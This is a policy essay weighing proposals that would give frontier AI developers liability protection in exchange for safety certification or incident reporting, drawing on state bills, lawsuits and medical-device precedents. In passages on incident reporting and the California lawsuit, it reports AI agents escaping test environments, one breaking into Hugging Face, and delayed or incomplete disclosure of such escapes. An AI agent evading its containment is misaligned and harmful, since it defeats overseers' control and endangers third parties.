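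Congress might also grant the protection without conditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* reports that the White House's 2026 AI framework recommends that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". This is close to the protection Ball would have developers earn. A developer that expects Congress to grant it unconditionally has good reason to wait.

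#### Similar offers outside AI

Ohio has made businesses a comparable offer since 2018. A company sued over a data breach has an affirmative defense against claims that its poor security was to blame if it had a written cybersecurity program that reasonably followed a recognized framework. The law's influence is hard to measure because companies don't register for the defense and can use it only after a breach leads to a lawsuit. Some companies also had to follow one of the listed frameworks already, such as hospitals under the federal security rules for health data, so even widespread good security among Ohio companies may not be due to the defense.

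The federal SAFETY Act of 2002 is better evidence, because companies have to apply for its protection. If the Department of Homeland Security approves an antiterrorism product or service, the Act limits the seller's liability for harm from terrorist attacks. The department has approved hundreds, so some companies will submit to a review to reduce their liability. However, these companies sell security, and government approval is a good advertisement for it. A frontier developer might get less commercial benefit from a certificate, though hospitals and banks could well prefer a certified model.

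This evidence suggests that some developers would volunteer if the protection were broad and the standards were clear, but not that they would accept demanding tests in return for the weaker protection legislators have been more willing to consider.

### A race to the bottom

A certifier needs clients, and a developer that can choose its certifier may prefer a lenient one. The committee's staff warned that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. If three certifiers shared five clients, each would have only one or two, and refusing a client a certificate could cost the certifier half its income or more.

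Ball's main answer is the rule that ends every client's protection when the commission revokes a certifier's license. He also suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from it. Later, lawmakers could judge certifiers by results, such as the number of incidents in which their clients' models injured someone. That could work for common injuries, but it might not expose a certifier that is careless about pathogens until the first epidemic.

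The threat of revocation is a weaker deterrent than it looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that protection saves a developer $100 million a year in expected damages, and that a lenient certifier's standards cost $20 million a year less to meet than a strict one's. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that the commission revokes the lenient certifier's license, which would leave the developer unprotected for the six months it needs to get a certificate elsewhere. Six months without protection would cost $50 million, so the lenient certifier adds $2.5 million a year in expected damages and saves $20 million. The strict certifier would be the better choice only if the chance of revocation were above 40 percent.

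Ball doesn't say whether revocation would also expose developers to lawsuits over harms that occurred while their certificates were valid. If revocation reached back three years, the developer could lose $350 million instead of $50 million, an expected loss of $17.5 million a year. That is nearly enough to make it choose the strict certifier. But Company A would also have to pay for years of its own ordinary carelessness because a certifier had mishandled Company B.

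A government may be willing to use a sanction like this once and then become reluctant to use it again. The best-known similar case comes from accounting. In 2002, federal prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, with obstruction of justice. A jury convicted the firm, which stopped auditing public companies, and clients with no connection to Enron had to find new auditors. Only four large accounting firms were left. In 2005, prosecutors investigating one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of destroying another firm.

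A regulator might be reluctant from the start to revoke an AI certifier's designation, because so few organizations are qualified for the job. A coalition of consumer and technology groups that opposed SB 813 complained that the bill's March text would make the Attorney General designate a certifier even if no applicant was good enough. If only one certifier had been designated, revoking its designation would have shut down the whole scheme.

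A legislature could add milder penalties, such as fining a certifier, barring it from taking new clients, or giving its current clients 90 days to find another. Officials would use these more readily, but a developer with 90 days to switch loses almost nothing by choosing a lenient certifier. The state could instead assign developers to certifiers and pay the certifiers from a common fund. That would remove most of the pressure to be lenient, but it would also remove the competition that was supposed to make private certifiers better than an agency.

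This premise is probably the weakest of the five. Competition could still produce better tests, but only if someone outside the market checked their quality, and Ball wanted private certifiers partly because he doubted the government could do that kind of work well.

### What legislatures have passed

The political premise looked reasonable when Ball published his framework, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and no state had yet passed a frontier safety law. The exchange would let a state respond to voters' worries about AI without forcing anything on an industry that had just defeated a mandate.

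Since then, California, New York and Illinois have enacted mandates, while SB 3444 stalled and SB 813 passed only without its protection from lawsuits.

The exchange had trouble partly because it attracts two sets of opponents. Industry groups dislike the standards, as they would under a mandate, and trial lawyers and consumer advocates dislike the legal protection. A legislator can win over the lawyers and consumer groups by weakening the protection, but that makes the bill less attractive to developers, as Ball conceded. By the time SB 813 had enough support to pass, it no longer offered developers legal protection in return for meeting the standards.

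A defender of the exchange can answer that the mandates passed because they require so little, while the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required more. On this view, the exchange is still the only realistic way to get serious tests. The record doesn't refute this more careful version of the premise, but it doesn't support it either, because SB 3444 left the tests entirely to the developers and SB 813 left them to the certifiers.

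Federal politics could still help the exchange. In September 2026 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws, and *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do*, a summary of the White House framework by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, lists SB 53 among the task force's possible targets. If the administration got rid of the state mandates, a voluntary scheme might be the most that safety advocates could hope for.

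The scheme that is adopted might not be Ball's, though. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the White House task force, may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. A single organization set up by the developers would avoid a race between certifiers, but it would lack the independence Ball wanted, and the companies would write their own standards together.

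### Waiving penalties for companies that report incidents

A legislature could also offer a much narrower exchange. If a developer promptly reported an incident, it would pay no regulatory penalty, but anyone it had injured could still sue.

The White House task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has discussed something similar for other industries. At its November 12 meeting, members considered ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). The group's vice chair, Emil Michael, also said that work was advancing on national standards under which AI developers would disclose safety incidents and exchange cybersecurity information,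 but the story doesn't mention any legal protection for them. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) notes that Reuters described possible approaches, not an adopted rule. A month before the meeting, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but so far it hasn't offered them legal protection for reporting.

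Companies seem to value liability protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from liability for certain monitoring and for sharing information about cyber threats with each other and the government. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that industry considers the law a pillar of collective defense. The law is due to expire on December 11, 2026.

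Aviation has an even closer model. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who report their own unintentional violations to NASA within ten days, and NASA has received well over a million reports. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so an AI version might exclude a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Legislators would have to decide whether getting reports of such incidents justified extending the waiver to them.

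The premise that AI companies withhold useful safety information has some support. OpenAI and other companies took weeks or months to disclose several incidents in which their agents had broken out of test environments, and in some cases disclosed them only after independent researchers had discovered them. Regulators and other developers could have used this information.

But a waiver alone might not be enough to get a developer to disclose an incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers and does $5 million of damage, and only the developer knows whose agent it was. The penalty is $10 million. If the developer says nothing, there is a 30 percent chance someone will find out anyway. Once the facts are public, the victim sues and wins.

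| Rule | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Same penalty whether or not the developer reports | $15 million | $4.5 million |
| No penalty for a developer that reports | $5 million | $4.5 million |
| No penalty for a developer that reports, double for one that does not | $5 million | $7.5 million |

This developer would stay silent even if the penalty were waived, because reporting would bring on the lawsuit. A legislature could also bar the lawsuit, at the victim's expense, or it could punish silence more heavily. If it doubled the penalty for concealment, reporting would cost the developer less than staying silent, and the victim would still be compensated.

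SB 53 already requires developers to report some incidents, and there is no reason to reward them for doing what the law requires. A waiver would be more useful for incidents the law doesn't cover, such as a break-in that injures nobody. It would also have to forgive something larger than SB 53's fines, which are too small to matter much to the biggest developers.

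## The charge that the exchange is an immunity giveaway

Most versions of the exchange would take away some of injured people's legal claims, which a waiver of regulatory penalties would not do. Critics call these versions a giveaway. Their charge assumes that the lost claims are worth something, that the public gets little safety in return, and that companies take less care when they have less to fear from lawsuits.

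### What the lawsuits are worth

The public loses something from a liability shield only if plaintiffs could otherwise win against AI developers. Courts haven't settled whether they can, but a growing number of plaintiffs are suing.

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without their usual safeguards, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped from the test environment, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but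 had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified.

Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety, in violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The deception claim is probably the stronger one, because the state has to show only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, not that anyone lost money by believing them. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count far more violations than that. In 2022 a California appeals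 court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, based on more than 200,000 violations.

Nuisance claims have a mixed record. Three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after California courts held them responsible for lead paint in homes, but in 2021 a California judge rejected similar claims against opioid manufacturers. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from the alleged violations, but he isn't seeking damages for Hugging Face.

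Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight other states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these eight mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Iowa added a claim about testing autonomous agents. Florida's Attorney General wants damages on behalf of the state's residents.

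Many of the private plaintiffs say that ChatGPT injured them or a relative. In October, the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Many of the group's cases are now coordinated in one California proceeding. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The families have chat logs as evidence, and the Character.AI settlement suggests that such cases can be worth settling, though a settlement sets no precedent.

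Victims of user misuse have a harder case. A woman suing over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out the suit, arguing that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. If courts generally accept this defense, a liability shield will block few misuse claims that would otherwise have succeeded. But a developer whose own tests had found that its model could help someone make a pathogen would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen that misuse.

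The least promising suit is probably the one four nonprofits filed on November 12 to halt advanced AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the suit's evidence that AI systems get around safety controls credible but its claims about existential threats speculative. A court is unlikely to stop an industry over a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

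Most of these suits could go ahead under most versions of the exchange. SB 3444 would bar none of them, and Ball's safe harbor would probably block only the one about the shooting. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have restricted them most, since a certificate for ChatGPT could have ended negligence cases like the Habib family's.

The pending suits are therefore good evidence that developers already face some liability, but not of what the public would give up under most versions of the exchange. SB 3444 and Ball's framework would mainly take away claims over disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose a pathogen kills 300 people, their families' losses come to $3 billion, and the families have a 20 percent chance of proving a developer was negligent. If the developer can pay, the families' claims are worth about $600 million before legal fees, which is a lot to lose in return for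 a published document.

### Conditions that other laws already impose

The public gains from the exchange only if a developer does something it wouldn't have done otherwise. In an interview with Munis, Weil called SB 3444's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would meet "a very weak requirement" and get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events. He has worked with lawmakers on bills that would increase developers' liability, so his opposition is no surprise. Lior, who studies AI liability, objected more to how little care the bill would require of a protected company.

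The timing supports Weil's argument. California's SB 53 took effect about five weeks before Cunningham filed SB 3444, so the largest developers already had to publish most of what his bill would require for liability protection.

The bill would have gone further than SB 53 for smaller frontier developers, because SB 53 requires only a simple report from them. The threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe also deters these companies least. A liability shield limited to them would have been a better exchange, but still not a good one unless the law specified what their tests had to include.

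SB 813 deserves this criticism less. When McNerney introduced the scheme in March 2025, no state had a frontier safety law, and certification would have been new. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff agreed that having outside experts evaluate developers was "a strong policy aim", but they objected to offering liability protection in exchange. They suggested that a certificate might be worth having without it, because business customers, consumers and government buyers would trust a certified developer.

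California can now test that idea, because the final version of SB 813 sets up certifiers without offering liability protection. If frontier developers hire them anyway once the system is running, the protection in the earlier versions was probably unnecessary. If they don't, supporters of the exchange will have a much stronger argument.

An exchange with fixed conditions also secures less additional work from developers as mandates spread. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly outside audits, so an exchange that required only an audit would add nothing new for them. A legislature could limit protection to work that no other law requires. Someone would then have to track what California, Illinois, New York and the European Union require, and adjust the conditions when those laws change.

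### Less reason to look for danger

According to the committee's staff, lawsuits compensate victims and make companies careful, while immunity "disincentivizes careful planning". They worried about companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. They argued that a company like the fleet owner, which puts certified self-driving cars on the road despite serious safety problems, would have a reason not to check its software for dangers. Nobody could accuse it of intentionally causing harm through a defect it had never found.

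This is hard to reconcile with the staff's own example, in which the fleet owner notices the problems, does nothing and still keeps its defense. A company that would keep its defense despite what it knows has no reason to stay ignorant. Ignorance helps only if a court might treat knowledge as intent, and the bill didn't make clear whether it should. California courts sometimes find willful misconduct when someone knows that serious injury is probable and goes ahead anyway, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised the company not to look for problems.

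Ignorance is a poor defense to an ordinary negligence claim, because the jury considers what a reasonable company would have found out. If victims have to prove intent or recklessness, the jury considers mainly what the company knew. SB 3444 therefore gives developers some reason to avoid looking for problems too. Ball's framework handles this better, because a developer can be grossly negligent without knowing about a danger. Refusing to run an obvious test might count as gross negligence.

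The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, argued that courts could take certification into account without a liability shield. It said a company that followed a certifier's good standards can present them as evidence of reasonable care, and that injured people shouldn't lose their rights because a certifier's standards were bad. The argument is mostly right, but it leaves out the company's uncertainty. Two juries may reach opposite verdicts on the same precautions, and a careful developer may spend years and millions of dollars winning a case. A shield would spare it that, but would also protect a careless developer whose certifier had missed something.

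A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity gave an example of what the March bill would have allowed. If an armed AI drone accidentally shot down a passenger plane, a developer that held a certificate and didn't intend the harm would owe the victims' families nothing. The coalition wrote that this would be true even if the Attorney General was already trying to remove the certifier's designation and the certifier had begun to withdraw the developer's certificate.

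A simple remedy for that last problem is to suspend the protection as soon as either proceeding begins. A suspension would be hard on developers that turned out to have done nothing wrong, but it would only expose them to the lawsuits that every other company faces. The coalition didn't want to fix the protection, however. It thought the best option was for lawmakers to regulate AI as they do other products that could cause substantial harm, without offering developers immunity in return.

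Developers might also do no more than certification requires. The committee's staff contrasted SB 1047, which would have set a minimum for AI safety, with SB 813, which they thought would set a ceiling and encourage "a 'check-the-box' approach". Suppose a developer gets its certificate in January and discovers in March that users can get around its safeguards in a way the certifier's tests don't cover. With full immunity, it has no legal reason to fix the problem before its next audit. It might fix it anyway to protect its reputation, and a certifier that monitored its clients all year could demand the fix, so the ceiling would depend on what the certifier required. But the certifier would first have to learn of the problem, probably from the developer, and it might hesitate to demand a fix for fear of losing a client.

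### Evidence from medical devices and drugs

A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it past the limit on its label. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court barred state-law claims over the catheter's design and labeling because the device had passed premarket approval, the strictest form of review at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The ruling also protects makers of other devices approved this way, but patients can still sue if a manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

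This shield requires extensive review. The Court noted that FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval, compared with about 20 on the lighter review most devices went through. Premarket approval is compulsory for the riskiest devices, so Congress and the Court in effect combined a mandate with protection from lawsuits. Some members of Congress still thought the protection went too far. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists three bills that would have overturned the decision, none of which became law.

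Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, used the decision to study how companies respond to a shield. If manufacturers cared about the new protection, they should have sought more approvals for the riskiest kinds of devices. Gentry and McMichael found that approvals in high-risk categories rose after the ruling relative to approvals in low-risk ones. Doctors also changed how they used medical devices, which is consistent with liability moving from manufacturers to physicians.

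Both sides can use this result. A critic can point out that companies brought more high-risk products to market once patients couldn't sue. A supporter can reply that the shield rewarded companies for passing the strictest review available, and that some of the new devices may have saved lives. The number of approvals doesn't show whether patients came to more harm. The change in doctors' behavior is a warning about the RISE Act, which would also leave the professional as the main person to sue. Doctors might use AI tools more carefully under the act, but they couldn't fix a flaw in a model.

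Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied something close to the opposite change. The FDA moved some established types of device, but not others, to a lighter form of review. Devices that left the strictest category would also lose their protection under *Riegel*. Rogers compared the two groups using linked FDA records, patents and insurance claims. After the FDA relaxed its review, more and better new technologies appeared, more companies entered the market, and medical procedures got cheaper. Severe injuries and deaths didn't increase, and they fell for mature technologies and where companies faced more liability.

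Rogers thinks safety standards and the threat of lawsuits may have partly substituted for the stricter review. If so, the critics are right that lawsuits encourage care. But the finding that less review before sale didn't make these devices more dangerous also weakens the case for requiring government approval of AI models. Neither conclusion applies easily to pandemics, because a defective device injures patients a few at a time, leaving victims who can sue and evidence the manufacturer can learn from.

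Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that medical device companies became less likely to introduce new products after lawsuits, as did competitors in the same product category. The decline didn't spread to other categories, and companies didn't file fewer patents. A liability shield might therefore get new AI products to market sooner, as its supporters hope. How much the public would gain depends on whether lawsuits had been holding back useful models or dangerous ones.

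#### A shield in one state

Michigan went further than the Supreme Court. Under a 1995 law, a drug company was generally immune from product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug and its label, unless the company had withheld information from the agency or bribed an official. Michigan's legislature repealed the immunity in 2023. Michigan's experience is weak evidence of how careful drug companies are without liability, because a company sells the same drug everywhere and patients in other states could still sue.

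About 4 percent of Americans live in Illinois. If a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages nationwide, and people in every state are equally likely to be hurt, an Illinois shield would save it only about $4 million. The developer would be almost as careful as before, and it wouldn't run a $10 million test to earn the protection. The main effect would be that injured people in Illinois would lose their claims.

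They might not be able to avoid this by suing in the developer's home state. In 2007, New Jersey's Supreme Court applied Michigan law to a Michigan man's suit against a New Jersey drug company, so he lost the benefit of New Jersey's more generous rules. The worry that a shield makes companies careless is therefore most serious for federal proposals, such as the RISE Act or Ball's framework if Congress adopted it. A state shield is more likely to be a bad bargain for its own residents.

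### Replies to the critics

Supporters of the exchange can answer that a presumption isn't immunity. This fully rebuts the charge against the May 2025 version of SB 813, and probably against Ohio's proposal. The bills' real weakness is that they offer developers so little.

Supporters can also make a shield fairer by excluding reckless or grossly negligent companies. But victims usually need a company's internal documents to prove that it was reckless, and a judge may dismiss the case before they can get them. Even a state attorney general can have trouble getting such documents. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI told Boone that it had engaged constructively with his office. A family with one lawyer would probably learn less. In the worm case, the owner of the ruined machines might never find out that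 an engineer had written a warning. A better shield would let plaintiffs see the relevant documents before the judge decides whether it applies, although the developer would then avoid less of the expensive litigation it wanted to escape.

The strongest reply is that without the exchange there might be no testing. In April 2025 this was a reasonable fear, at least about testing that outsiders could check. It is less reasonable now that three states and the EU have mandates. It would become reasonable again if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them. Even then, developers would have some reason to test without the exchange, because they could be sued.

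The next table applies the three criticisms to the main proposals. The last column assumes that the protection applied nationwide.

| Proposal | Claims people would lose | Safety gained beyond existing mandates | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's framework | Misuse claims, unless the developer was grossly negligent or worse | Depends on the certifier | Less care against misuse |
| SB 813, March 2025 | Nearly all injury and property claims | Depends on the certifier | Much less care, by developers and users of certified AI |
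| SB 813, May 2025 | Almost none | Depends on the certifier | Little change |
| SB 3444 | Negligence claims after the largest disasters | Almost none from large developers | Less care, mainly by developers that could have paid |
| RISE Act | Most claims against the developer over professional advice | Disclosure of hidden instructions and known failures | Less by developers, perhaps more by professionals |

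The charge fits the March version of SB 813 and SB 3444 best, for different reasons. SB 813 might have got the public something useful, but it would have taken away far too many legal claims in return. SB 3444 would have taken away fewer claims, but it would have got almost nothing in return from the companies most likely to build the most dangerous models. The charge is weaker against Ball's framework, and a legislature that found a strict enough certifier might reasonably accept his terms.

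### Bessent and the antitrust waiver

Opposition to protecting AI companies from lawsuits crosses party lines. Members of both parties raised worries about AI when Treasury Secretary Bessent, a member of a Republican administration, testified to the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, according to *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026). Representative Juan Vargas, a California Democrat, asked him what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent answered that the government shouldn't give the labs a liability exemption, "which is what they are asking for," and that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators liable for what they build. He also urged members of both houses not to consider a waiver, according to *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (Bracken, 2026).

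He repeated the point on CNBC, in remarks that Pringle quoted in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026). He argued that a lab shouldn't be able to warn of a 10 percent chance of extinction and then ask the government to take over its liability. He also blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face break-in and said the labs could slow down whenever they liked.

Three days before the hearing, Amodei published an essay asking for a different kind of legal protection. He wanted leading developers to slow down together and agree on safety standards. Because such agreements between competitors risk breaking antitrust law, he asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) also reports that Lehane, of OpenAI, didn't think a waiver was necessary. An antitrust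 waiver would protect companies from claims that they had colluded, but it wouldn't stop the family of someone killed by a pathogen from suing for negligence.

Bessent was wrong about what Amodei had requested. His warning fits SB 3444 much better, though OpenAI had disowned that bill's safe harbor in May. He still had reason to suspect that some companies would like protection from lawsuits.

An antitrust waiver has its own critics. Wright quotes Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the idea. Alvaro Bedoya, a former Democratic member of the commission, accused the companies of using fear of AI to justify a cartel. They object that developers might use safety talks to limit competition, which would be a problem even if every injured person kept the right to sue.

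Bessent and the CITED coalition both oppose a liability shield, but the coalition wants compulsory regulation, while Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. His position is hard to reconcile with the White House framework's advice that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models.
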